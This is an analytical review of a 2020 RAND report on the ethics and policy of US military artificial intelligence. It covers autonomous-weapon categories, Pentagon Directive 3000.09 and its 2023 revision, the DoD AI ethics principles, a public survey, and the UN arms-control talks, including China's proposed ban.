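# Forrest E. Morgan's RAND report on US military-AI policy and attitudes

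## The RAND study, its methods and its terms

The United States, China and Russia are developing military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), from software that searches drone footage to weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines the ethical problems these uses raise and what the US Air Force should do about them. Forrest E. Morgan, Benjamin Boudreaux, Andrew J. Lohn, Mark Ashby, Christian Curriden, Kelly Klima and Derek Grossman wrote the report for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation best known for its work for the US Department of Defense.

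Morgan, the lead author, spent 27 years in the Air Force and was a senior political scientist at RAND from 2003 until he retired in 2019, according to his Carnegie Mellon University staff profile. Much of his earlier work dealt with escalation, the way a conflict grows in scope or violence. RAND's list of his publications includes *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), on managing escalation, and a 2015 study of confrontations with nuclear-armed regional powers.

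Kenneth Bray, the Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources, commissioned the study. RAND carried it out within Project AIR FORCE, the division that serves as the Air Force's federally funded centre for studies and analysis. The team set out to learn which military applications of AI existed or would emerge in the next 10 to 15 years, what legal and moral issues they raised, how sensitive US citizens were to those issues, and what China and Russia were building. Behind these questions was a worry that the United States might fight at a disadvantage if it held back on ethical grounds and its rivals did not, and that an opponent might exploit its scruples. The last research question was how the Air Force could get the most benefit from military AI while limiting the risks. This assumes that the Air Force will use the technology, and the research questions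 did not include whether it should abstain altogether.

The team did its research between October 2017 and September 2018 and delivered the report in October 2018, but it was not approved for public release until March 2020. The team warns in the preface that by then the text was out of date, because new organisations had appeared and officials had taken important steps on many of the topics. A few footnotes cite documents from as late as July 2019, but the interviews, the survey and the analysis date from 2018. The horizon of 10 to 15 years therefore ends between 2028 and 2033. The account of the technology is also dated. Its main examples of progress are image recognition, self-driving cars and game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The team thought human-level performance on language-heavy tasks was proving harder to reach, a judgement that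 large language models made obsolete within a few years.

### Who or what decides to attack

Morgan and colleagues take their general definition of AI from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which describes it as computers doing what would normally take human intelligence. They concede that this definition shifts, because tasks soon stop counting as AI once machines do them routinely. Autonomy is a more useful concept for their purposes. Anyone who delegates a task gives up some control over how it gets done. A machine that follows a complete script of known rules has low autonomy and is only automated, while one free to proceed without rules or boundaries would be fully autonomous. Nearly all real machines fall in between.

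Morgan and his coauthors classify weapons by a person's role in relation to the "loop", a term from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon is semiautonomous. It may find and queue up targets by itself, but it attacks only when an operator approves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon has supervised autonomy. It finds and attacks targets unprompted while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon is fully autonomous, and nobody can intervene.

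The Aegis system, which defends US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles, shows how little hardware separates these arrangements. Its operators choose among several settings, or "doctrines". Under Semi-Auto and Auto SM, the human stays in the loop. Under Auto-Special, which exists for attacks too heavy for the crew to coordinate a defence against, the human is only on the loop. Changing from one to another takes the push of a button. (The authors date the "Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense System" to 1983. That year fits Aegis as a whole: the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), a fact file, gives 1983 for the commissioning of the first Aegis ship, USS Ticonderoga, and lists ballistic missile defence among later upgrades.)

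If a button or a software update can move a weapon from one category to another, the category mostly describes how a crew is using the weapon at a given moment, not what the weapon can do. When missiles arrive faster than a person can react, an operator who is formally on the loop cannot meaningfully intervene, so the weapon is fully autonomous in practice. An adversary cannot easily tell which setting is in use. Morgan and colleagues compare this problem with proving the use of chemical weapons, which is hard even when investigators have physical evidence, and autonomy might leave almost none. They also caution engineers that switching between settings may be technically trivial but still unsafe unless the designers planned the controls for it from the start.

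The phrase "in the loop" also leaves unclear how much of a weapon's activity a human must approve. Some weapons loiter over an area for a long time and strike more than once. A commander who approves the launch might count as "in the loop" for everything the weapon does afterwards, which stretches the phrase considerably. The authors point this out, but their own use of "autonomous" is similarly unclear. They describe lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons that hunt and destroy targets with no human in control of the engagement, and then recommend that any such systems should normally run semiautonomously, with an operator approving each use of lethal force. The recommendation makes sense only if "autonomous" refers to what the weapon can do, whatever its current setting.

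The Defense Science Board also distinguishes autonomy in motion from autonomy at rest. Autonomy in motion covers machines that act in the physical world, such as robotic vehicles and loitering missiles. Autonomy at rest is software that analyses or advises. One example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses AI to find objects in drone imagery. Morgan and his co-authors argue that autonomy at rest can also be dangerous. For example, a program could misread intelligence data and flag the wrong building. An analyst could then pass the result up the chain of command, with each level adding its own recommendation. People would still order and carry out the strike, but the general who ordered it might believe that people, rather than software, had identified the target.

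### Three classes of risk

Drawing on the literature and the interviews, the report sorts the risks of military AI into three classes. *Ethical and legal* risks include violations of the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military aim and take precautions in attack. They also include the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for what a machine did, the objection that death by algorithm offends human dignity, and threats to human rights and privacy. *Operational* risks concern whether the system works as its users intend. Operators may trust it too much or too little, enemies may hack it or corrupt its training data, and complex systems may interact in ways nobody foresaw. *Strategic* risks arise between states. Leaders may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are exposed,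 fighting may escalate at machine speed, the technology may spread to terrorists, and AI that can locate nuclear launchers may weaken deterrence.

Morgan and his coauthors admit that the categories overlap. A border sentry robot that mistakes a farmer for a gunman has failed operationally, has broken the rule on distinguishing civilians, and may have started a crisis with a neighboring country. The classification works best as a checklist of questions to ask about one system.

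The study does not cover existential risk from artificial general intelligence, the prospect that machines with broad human-level or greater abilities might threaten humanity as a whole. Morgan and colleagues consider only systems already in development or with a real chance of deployment within 10 to 15 years, and they exclude this risk because in 2018 they thought a superintelligence unlikely in that time. They do not argue that the danger is unreal, and they refer readers to other work on it.

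### The expert interviews

The team drew on its reading to write interview questions and short fictional scenarios, or vignettes. It tried these out on experts, then used the vignettes to develop a survey of the public.

The team found its experts through publications, blogs, news articles, its own knowledge and suggestions from the Air Force. It invited about 30 people and held structured interviews with 24 of them, then spoke informally with five more. Of the 24, 17 had expertise in AI, five in China and four in Russia, with two people counted under both AI and China. Twenty-three were men, nine had government experience and seven had served in the armed forces. Several had also written some of the literature that the team reviewed. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* is the source for the report's account of Aegis, and Edward Geist had co-written a RAND paper on AI and nuclear war with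 Lohn, one of the report's authors. Agreement between the interviews and the published sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent.

Each interview lasted at most an hour. The plan allowed ten minutes for the benefits and risks of AI in war, ten for ethics and thirty for two or three vignettes. For every vignette, the interviewer asked whether the story was clear and plausible and what risks it presented. A final prompt, on the risks of deciding *not* to use the technology, directly addressed the Air Force's worry about restraint.

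Two researchers separately coded the answers to the general questions and counted how often each benefit or risk came up. They did not code the responses to the vignettes, which appear in the report only as discussion. The experts had strong opinions and the interviewers let them talk, so some didn't hear every question and none got through all ten vignettes. Some risks may therefore have low counts because the hour-long interviews ran out of time. The RAND team decided against advanced regressions because the experts were using different definitions of AI and different time frames. The team did measure the consistency of the answers using Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, and got 0.75 for benefits and 0.13 for risks. With 24 people, a few different answers could change either figure considerably.

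### From vignette to survey question

Eight of the ten vignettes dealt with particular military tasks, including drone swarms, a checkpoint robot that reads faces, faked videos of foreign leaders and a fighter jet that takes over from a distracted pilot. The other two explored how AI might escalate a conflict. The first of the ten concerned the High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which homes in on signals from enemy air defence radars.

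The vignette imagined an autonomous version that flies to an area marked out by an operator, loiters there and searches for radars. By default a person must approve each target, but the missile also has a mode in which it attacks unaided. The experts were to consider three uses:

- The Air Force sends several of the missiles against a large military installation, miles from any civilian buildings, to spare its pilots and aircraft. Operators approve every target.
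- The missiles lose contact with the pilots, switch modes and attack any radar that comes on.
- Contact fails in the same way, but the installation now stands close to homes and schools.

For the public, the team cut its vignettes to single sentences in plain language. In one item, the team asked whether the US military could ethically use missiles that find and destroy "enemy targets" in a war zone by themselves, but "only if the missiles have human authorization". A second item described such missiles without authorization, and a third described them close to civilians, again without authorization.

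The survey kept the three-step structure but left out much of the content. It replaced radars with "enemy targets", which could equally be people. It also omitted the marked-out area, the pilots the missile was meant to protect, and the broken radio link that was the reason for letting the missile act alone. Someone who could accept the destruction of a radar set after a lost signal might reasonably reject the sentence in the survey. The words "only if" also make disagreement with the first item hard to interpret, because a person who would ban the missiles outright and a person who sees no need for authorization both have grounds to disagree, for opposite reasons.

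Only the last 16 of the 26 survey items match the vignettes well, although the authors describe the questionnaire as derived from them. The first ten are broader statements, for example that war is always wrong or that the United States should work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons.

### The survey sample

Morgan and colleagues surveyed the public for two reasons. First, public opinion in a democracy can strengthen or undermine a weapon's legitimacy. Second, the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of armed conflict dating from 1899, appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Opponents of autonomous weapons cite the clause, so public opinion has some legal bearing. Earlier American surveys by Charli Carpenter in 2013 and Michael Horowitz in 2016 had asked only a few general questions.

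About 30 RAND employees tested the questionnaire before the team posted it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to be in the United States. They received $0.71 for work the team expected to take ten minutes, or a little over $4 an hour. They rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The team considered whether a foreign government might have flooded the survey with false answers, but judged the chance remote because the survey was online for only a few hours and had not been announced.

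In the summary, the authors write that they gave the survey to "approximately 2,500 people". The appendix reports 2,047 responses, of which 1,586 remained after cleaning. Most of those removed were the fastest and slowest tenths. The team also discarded responses from anyone who gave the same answer throughout, skipped more than three quarters of the questions or otherwise seemed to answer in bad faith. The published percentages are based on the remaining 1,586 respondents, who differed from the US population in several ways.

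| | Survey participants (%) | US population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 56 | 49 |
| White | 75 | 61 |
| Black | 8 | 13 |
| Hispanic | 6 | 18 |
| Democrat | 44 | 31 |
| Republican | 21 | 24 |
| Independent | 31 | 42 |
| Four-year college degree | 53 | 30 |
| Household income of $51,000 or more | 49 | 63 |

For two of the questions, the authors give a margin of error of 2 percent. That is about right for a random sample of this size, but the respondents were volunteers on a website, and the margin does not cover the error that comes from who chose to take part. The sample also had too many Democrats and too many men. Republicans in the survey accepted autonomy more readily than Democrats, so the surplus of Democrats probably makes the country look warier than it was. Women favoured a ban more strongly than men, so the surplus of men probably has the opposite effect.

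## Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons and AI ethics

Morgan and colleagues believe the United States was holding back on military AI, as the Air Force assumed when it worried that scruples would put the country at a disadvantage. They describe official US policy as one of restraint, despite a long history of building weapons with some ability to find their own targets. As evidence, they cite statements by senior officials, a missile that the Navy withdrew and a string of accidents.

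### The evidence of restraint

In April 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, promised that the Pentagon would use autonomy "only to empower humans" and would not leave decisions about lethal force to machines. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee in July 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". These were the views of two officials and did not bind their successors. Work was also promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep the US military ahead of its rivals partly through AI, so it helped him to reassure people. Other officials sounded less cautious. In 2015 Ray Mabus, the secretary of the Navy, predicted that the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought.

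The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile is better evidence because it concerns what the Navy did. The missile could loiter over an area, search for ships and attack the ones it found. According to the RAND report, the Navy briefly had it in this configuration in the early 1990s but never used it that way, and withdrew it for fear that it would hit the wrong ships. Work on an anti-ship Tomahawk later resumed, in competition with the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which its developers advertise as able to choose and attack targets without satellite navigation or radio contact.

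Two of the accidents involved Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range. During the 1991 Gulf War, the crew of USS Missouri thought an Iraqi missile was coming and fired chaff, which confuses radar. A Phalanx on the nearby USS Jarrett, set to find targets by itself, detected the chaff and opened fire. Four rounds hit the Missouri but injured no one. In a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy plane was towing a target for Japanese forces to shoot down. A Phalanx locked on to the plane instead and destroyed it, but the crew ejected and survived. In other accidents in 2003, Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado, killing two airmen, and a US Navy aircraft, killing its pilot. Operators were on the loop, supervising the Patriots, but did not prevent these deaths. Morgan and colleagues say the operators trusted the system too much.

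Morgan and his colleagues suggest that memories of such incidents help explain why the military cancelled so many promising programmes or left them unused. By their own account, however, fear of mistakes was clearly the reason only for the Tomahawk, and two other programmes ended for different reasons. The Navy cancelled the X-47B, a drone that had autonomously landed on an aircraft carrier and refuelled in the air, because of its cost and lack of stealth. An AI system meant to rewrite nuclear war plans in three days instead of 18 months lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed.

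Phalanx and Patriot also stayed in use after the accidents. Morgan and colleagues reasonably explain that a crew under attack by many missiles needs a machine's speed and cannot wait, whereas an attacker picks the time and place and can call off a strike that endangers civilians. It is therefore fair to describe US practice as restrained with offensive autonomous weapons, but not with defensive ones.

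### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its written rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. It amended the directive in 2017, during or shortly before the RAND team's work, and replaced it with a longer text in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, found that the new text does not radically change the policy.

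The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* covers lethal and nonlethal weapons from design through use in combat. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator monitors and can stop, which Morgan and colleagues classify separately. A semiautonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not just a model of tank. A missile that searches for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even if a person launched it and chose the search area.

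The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. Image-analysis software such as Project Maven's therefore appears to fall outside it, even when people use the software's results to choose targets.

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and Morgan and colleagues call the concept somewhat nebulous. The rule applies to the use of force in general, not to each attack. Officials who review a weapon must look for human judgment both in how the military plans to use it and in how it operates. A commander could exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and leave the individual attacks to the weapon. The directive does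 not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

The directive also requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so it allows long patrols over large areas if the commander intends them.

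Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must test again after changes, some of which may require a new trial of the whole system. The aim is to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target to an acceptable level. The directive explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could meet that standard by never attacking.

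Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve a weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check the provision for human judgment, the limits on time and area, the risk of failure, the testing and the legal review. A weapon with both autonomous and semiautonomous modes also needs this approval, and a substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets can require new approval. Research and early design work come before formal development and do not need approval.

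Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semiautonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects, not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting objects
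- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as some kinds of jamming do.

The exemption for defending bases and ships seems to cover Phalanx and Patriot when they fire at incoming missiles, so the systems behind the accidents could be exempt from the senior review. They would still have to meet the directive's standards for human judgment, testing and legality. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for any other autonomous weapon if there is an urgent military need, but the rest of the directive still applies.

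### How advanced the policy was

The RAND report covers little of the directive. Its chapters on risk and on US policy include the "appropriate levels" standard and the limit on engagement time, but omit the senior review, the exemptions and the waiver. Even so, Morgan and colleagues call the directive the world's most advanced public statement of policy on autonomous weapons.

They base this judgment mostly on how little other countries had published, and they do not compare the directive with other countries' rules in any detail. Russia and China had not announced any restraints, and US allies had no clear policies. The closest equivalent in the report is a British paper from August 2018 that explained how people could keep control at each stage of a weapon's life, but it was a submission to UN talks. The judgment is plausible as a claim about how much detail the Pentagon had made public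 by 2018, but it does not show that the rules were strict.

The authors were also not well placed to be neutral. They interviewed Paul Scharre, who, according to the introduction to his *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a commentary on the new version of the directive, led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. They praise the directive while advising the Air Force on how to avoid a public backlash against "killer robots".

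The Pentagon has published its rules but not how it applies them. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Later that year the trade publication DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked whether the Pentagon had approved any autonomous systems, and officials again gave no information about specific weapons.

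This silence could reflect restraint, if the armed forces have not proposed any weapon that needed the review, or it could mean that they classify weapons in ways that avoid it. The exemption for semiautonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, and an article in Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semiautonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

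### Who answers for a mistake

One of the main objections to autonomous weapons is that they leave nobody to hold accountable. Accountability deters people from doing harm, gives someone a reason to check that an attack is lawful, and establishes who owes amends afterwards. Critics such as Human Rights Watch argue that none of this works when a machine chooses the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense. The commander did not pick the target, and the programmers and testers did not decide to use the weapon. The law of armed conflict also doesn't let victims sue for negligence, as they could under domestic law.

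The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual requires people to obey the law, and the rules on attacks "do not impose obligations on the weapons themselves". Anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must therefore not use it when they expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians. The duty to take precautions may be greater when a weapon has more autonomous functions. The Pentagon's lawyers also expect autonomy to help forces obey the law in many cases, for example by making attacks more precise.

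Critics reply that it is unclear who "uses" such a weapon. A general may approve its deployment, a planner may set the search area and a sergeant may launch it hours before it fires, so each can say the others were responsible. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive partly addresses this problem by requiring appropriate care from anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon. All three people therefore have a duty, but the directive does not specify how to divide the blame.

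Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone took care. The manual's rule on excessive harm depends on what the user expected. If a well-tested weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in a way nobody foresaw and kills the passengers, the general, the planner and the sergeant may all have done their duty. Ordinary weapons also malfunction without anyone being at fault, but Morgan and colleagues note that complex AI systems are especially prone to unpredictable behaviour, so such cases could become more common. The manual establishes who has legal duties before an attack, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for the result. Morgan and colleagues describe both positions without choosing between them in this part of the report.

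### The report's advice on human control

Morgan's team recommends allowing more autonomy than Work's promise did. Operators should approve each lethal attack by default, but some weapons should also be able to run under supervision only, or with full autonomy, when the tactical situation requires it. If an enemy starts using fully autonomous weapons, US forces should be able to match it within the law. The team's survey suggested that the public might accept this. Commanders should write rules of engagement that set the degree of human control for different situations. All of these weapons should have failsafe controls that let operators override them promptly.

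A military can match an enemy's switch to full autonomy only if it knows the switch has happened, and Morgan and his coauthors concede elsewhere that outsiders can hardly tell which mode a weapon is in. A military that wanted to switch could easily persuade itself that the other side had done so first.

A more basic problem with the advice on override is that the report defines a fully autonomous weapon as one in which nobody can intervene. Full autonomy is also most useful where intervention is hardest. If an enemy jams the radio signals between a weapon and its operator, the weapon cannot receive an order to stop. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already developing aircraft that could find targets as a team without contact with people.

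Designers can only decide beforehand what a fully autonomous weapon will do if it loses contact with its commander. Morgan and colleagues recommend limiting how long it searches, where it goes and what it attacks, and suggest that a weapon that strays outside its area might end its mission and return to base. These precautions are sensible, but a commander who learns after the link fails that refugees have entered the area or that the enemy has surrendered cannot call off the attack. Guaranteeing an override would require the weapon to stop attacking whenever it lost contact, which would remove much of the reason for making it fully autonomous.

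Morgan and his coauthors do not settle whether operators must always be able to override an autonomous weapon. In their chapter on risk, they want operators to be able to intervene as far as the mission allows, but in their conclusions they demand override controls in all cases. The 2023 directive does not settle the question either. It requires a weapon to end an engagement or ask for operator input if it cannot finish within its limits, but losing contact with the operator does not by itself trigger that rule.

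### The five AI ethics principles

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an independent panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, proposed a set of ethical principles for military AI. It held public listening sessions first, including one at Carnegie Mellon University, as Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* describes. The secretary of defense adopted five principles on 21 February 2020, and the Department of Defense reprints them in the 2023 directive:

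- *Responsible*: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
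- *Governable*: people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The principles apply to the department's AI in general, so they cover software that recommends targets, which the directive seems to leave out. But like the directive, they depend heavily on how the word "appropriate" is interpreted.

All this happened after the RAND team finished its research, and the report's chapters on US policy and recommendations do not discuss the principles. The team nevertheless asked for reliable and predictable systems, information that lets an operator see why a system acted as it did, and options to intervene. These design criteria correspond roughly to "reliable", "traceable" and "governable".

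The RAND criteria are more specific about combat than the board's principles. For example, operators should be able to intervene fastest when a weapon is attacking near civilians, a distinction the "governable" principle doesn't make. However, the team has no design criterion to match "equitable", although it mentions biased training data as a risk to human rights. The similarities are not evidence that the report influenced the board, because a US government paper for the UN talks in 2017 had already called for understandable controls, traceable feedback and clear ways to deactivate a weapon.

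### The 2023 revision and the directive's status in 2026

In January 2023 the Pentagon expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding the five principles, a flowchart showing when a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers. Only government employees and serving military personnel serve in the group. The new version also limits the area in which a weapon may attack, while the passage Morgan and colleagues quote from the older version limits only the time. The definition of an autonomous weapon no longer includes the word "human" before "operator", but this changes nothing because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The directive still does not cover cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop that other policies already did.

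Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision had made a vague review process usable without adding major new limits. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons. Both assessments can be right, since developers who know which approvals a weapon needs can get them more easily.

The directive was still US policy in March 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). That June, President Donald Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). He also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer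 be in force. The five principles are binding for autonomous weapons as long as that text is in force. It is less certain whether the 2020 memorandum still governs the department's other uses of AI.

A Senate panel also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). If such rules became law, the Pentagon could not change them on its own the way it can change a directive.

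The Pentagon is organising to use more autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The reluctant commanders described in the RAND report would have had little need for such a command, but the 2023 directive does not prevent the Pentagon from creating one.

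## The US position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The United States defends the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", abroad as well as at home, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty. Its main text sets out scope and procedure, and the limits on weapons are in protocols that the parties add over time. Each state can decide which protocols to join. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently.

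The parties take decisions by consensus, so one state can block a protocol even if it could have declined to join. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule in the talks on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as other campaigners did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but neither the United States nor China has joined those treaties.

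The talks began in May 2014 as informal meetings of experts, where governments exchanged views. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. It had a formal mandate to make recommendations, but not to negotiate a treaty. (Morgan and colleagues place these two events in 2017 and 2018, although their own footnotes cite papers with the earlier dates.)

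### Judgment or control

Many advocates of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control". Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote in a briefing paper for the 2016 meeting that people should exercise this control while they design, develop and train a system, during attacks, and afterwards through arrangements that hold someone accountable.

The US delegation told the same meeting that the phrase was "subjective and thus difficult to understand". It preferred "appropriate human judgment", which it said covered the whole development and use of a weapon, not only the decision to attack. Neither objection is strong. "Appropriate" is at least as subjective as "meaningful", and Morgan and colleagues concede that it needs more definition. Roff and Moyes's version of control already covered the weapon's whole life.

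The more important difference is between "judgment" and "control". A commander can meet the US standard of judgment before launching a missile, even if the missile later loses its radio link. A standard of control might prohibit that missile, depending on how strictly states interpret it.

In a white paper for the experts' group in November 2017, the United States said that good judgment depends on controls that operators can understand and on "rigorous and realistic" testing, so that commanders can reasonably expect to know what a weapon will do in different conditions. This position is coherent, because a commander who can predict a weapon's behaviour has less need to supervise it, but it relies heavily on the tests. Morgan and colleagues warn that test designers cannot anticipate every situation, and that doing so is hardest for the systems that militaries want for unpredictable environments.

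### Whether a ban would cost lives

In August 2018 the US delegation argued that talk of meaningful human control "risks obscuring the genuine challenges", and that the real aim was to help ensure that weapons do what commanders and operators intend. More autonomy could help achieve that. If self-guided weapons hit their intended targets more often, they would kill fewer civilians by mistake, and a ban on all such weapons would give up that benefit.

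Advocates reasonably reply that the treaty they propose would prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without human judgment and control, but would let militaries use the same sensors and guidance in weapons that wait for an operator's approval. Much of the gain in accuracy would therefore survive. Human Rights Watch adds that leaders may fight more readily when machines take the risks, which would shift the burden of war from soldiers to civilians. More attacks could kill more bystanders overall, even if each attack killed fewer.

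The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees with the Pentagon's lawyers that people, not weapons, bear the legal duties in an attack. If a weapon carries out an intention formed hours earlier, the attack may no longer be one that a lawful commander would choose.

The remaining US argument rests on cases where nobody can approve an attack in time, because missiles are arriving too fast or the enemy has jammed the link. In those cases, a strict ban could lead to more deaths, at least among the defenders. In 2018, neither side had the data to determine how many, or whether they would outnumber the deaths from machine errors and extra wars without a ban. Morgan and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not definitively evaluate the US claim.

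### Why the main military powers opposed a treaty

By 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, listed 26 states that supported a ban. Most were developing countries without advanced military AI. The United States, Britain and Russia expected large benefits from the technology and did not want new rules that could slow it down. They also held that the law of armed conflict already protected civilians well enough.

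Russia also objected that nobody had properly defined the weapons in question. It accepted the need for a "due level of human control" but wanted each state to decide what that meant, and suggested that algorithms written by people could count. Almost any weapon is under human control by that standard. This weakens one of the more hopeful findings in the RAND report, that states were moving towards consensus on some human involvement in all military action, because they were agreeing on a phrase that each could interpret as it liked.

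Morgan and his coauthors doubt a treaty mainly because compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a crew can switch a weapon's software to another mode as soon as the inspectors leave. Each state would therefore have to trust its rivals to comply, and a government that suspected cheating would have a reason to cheat first.

This is a serious problem, but it applies just as much to the voluntary measures that Morgan and colleagues prefer as to a treaty. States have also accepted other bans that are hard to check, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

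### China's proposed ban

China was the one major military power to call for a ban, and suggested the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. In a 2018 paper for the experts' group, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- *lethality*: a payload sufficient to kill
- *autonomy*: no human intervention or control during the whole task
- *impossibility of termination*: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
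- *indiscriminate effect*: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- *evolution*: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

The third item alone exempts every weapon with a human on the loop from the ban. Even an Aegis ship in its most automatic setting would be exempt, because the crew can still switch the system off. A loitering munition that nobody can recall would be banned only if it also learned and changed its behaviour unpredictably. The fourth item narrows the ban further, since the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Morgan and colleagues conclude that the ban would probably not affect any weapon that China or the United States had or was planning, and they doubt that China's humanitarian concern was sincere. However, they say the list may show what limits China intends to set for itself.

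Morgan and his co-authors are not fully consistent about what China wanted. In the chapter on China, they report that Beijing found both "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" too vague and wanted precise definitions for a binding law. In the findings, they write that China would let each state decide what such concepts mean.

Morgan and his co-authors also consider whether China would keep to a ban, based on its record with other weapons. China openly makes landmines and cluster munitions, and has never signed the treaties against them. After it joined the laser protocol, it stopped producing the ZM-87, which could blind people permanently. Its newer laser weapons reportedly cause only temporary blindness, though outsiders cannot easily confirm this. Its compliance with the chemical and biological weapons treaties has been poor but has improved. Morgan and his co-authors conclude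 that China shows more restraint where it has signed a treaty than where it has not. This is a reason to negotiate a treaty even if verification would be weak, but they do not discuss it in their recommendations.

### The search for an ethical weakness

The Air Force asked whether China, Russia or the United States had ethical or cultural limits that an opponent could exploit. Morgan and colleagues found no specific exploitable weakness in any of the three "at this time".

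This is partly because the rivals had their own reasons for caution. No commander wants a weapon that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can hack, and Morgan and his co-authors suspect that the Chinese and Russian leaderships, which value central control, may worry about this even more than others. Experts on Russia also pointed to 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass on the alarm.

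However, the finding takes up only a few lines at the end of the report's summary, and the team describes no separate test for such weaknesses. It also fits awkwardly with the preceding passage, which states that China and Russia do not seem to share American ethical concerns and that the Air Force should therefore continue to develop military AI wherever the benefits justify the costs. In a separate commentary, Boudreaux, a co-author, was more sceptical of the supposed "ethics gap", which he compared with the bomber and space gaps that had worried earlier American strategists.

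### What the authors preferred to a treaty

The report recommends closer cooperation with allies and confidence-building measures with rivals instead of a ban. Allies should share technology and align their policies so that their forces can use AI systems together. The United States should look for common interests with China and Russia, such as preventing accidents and unwanted escalation.

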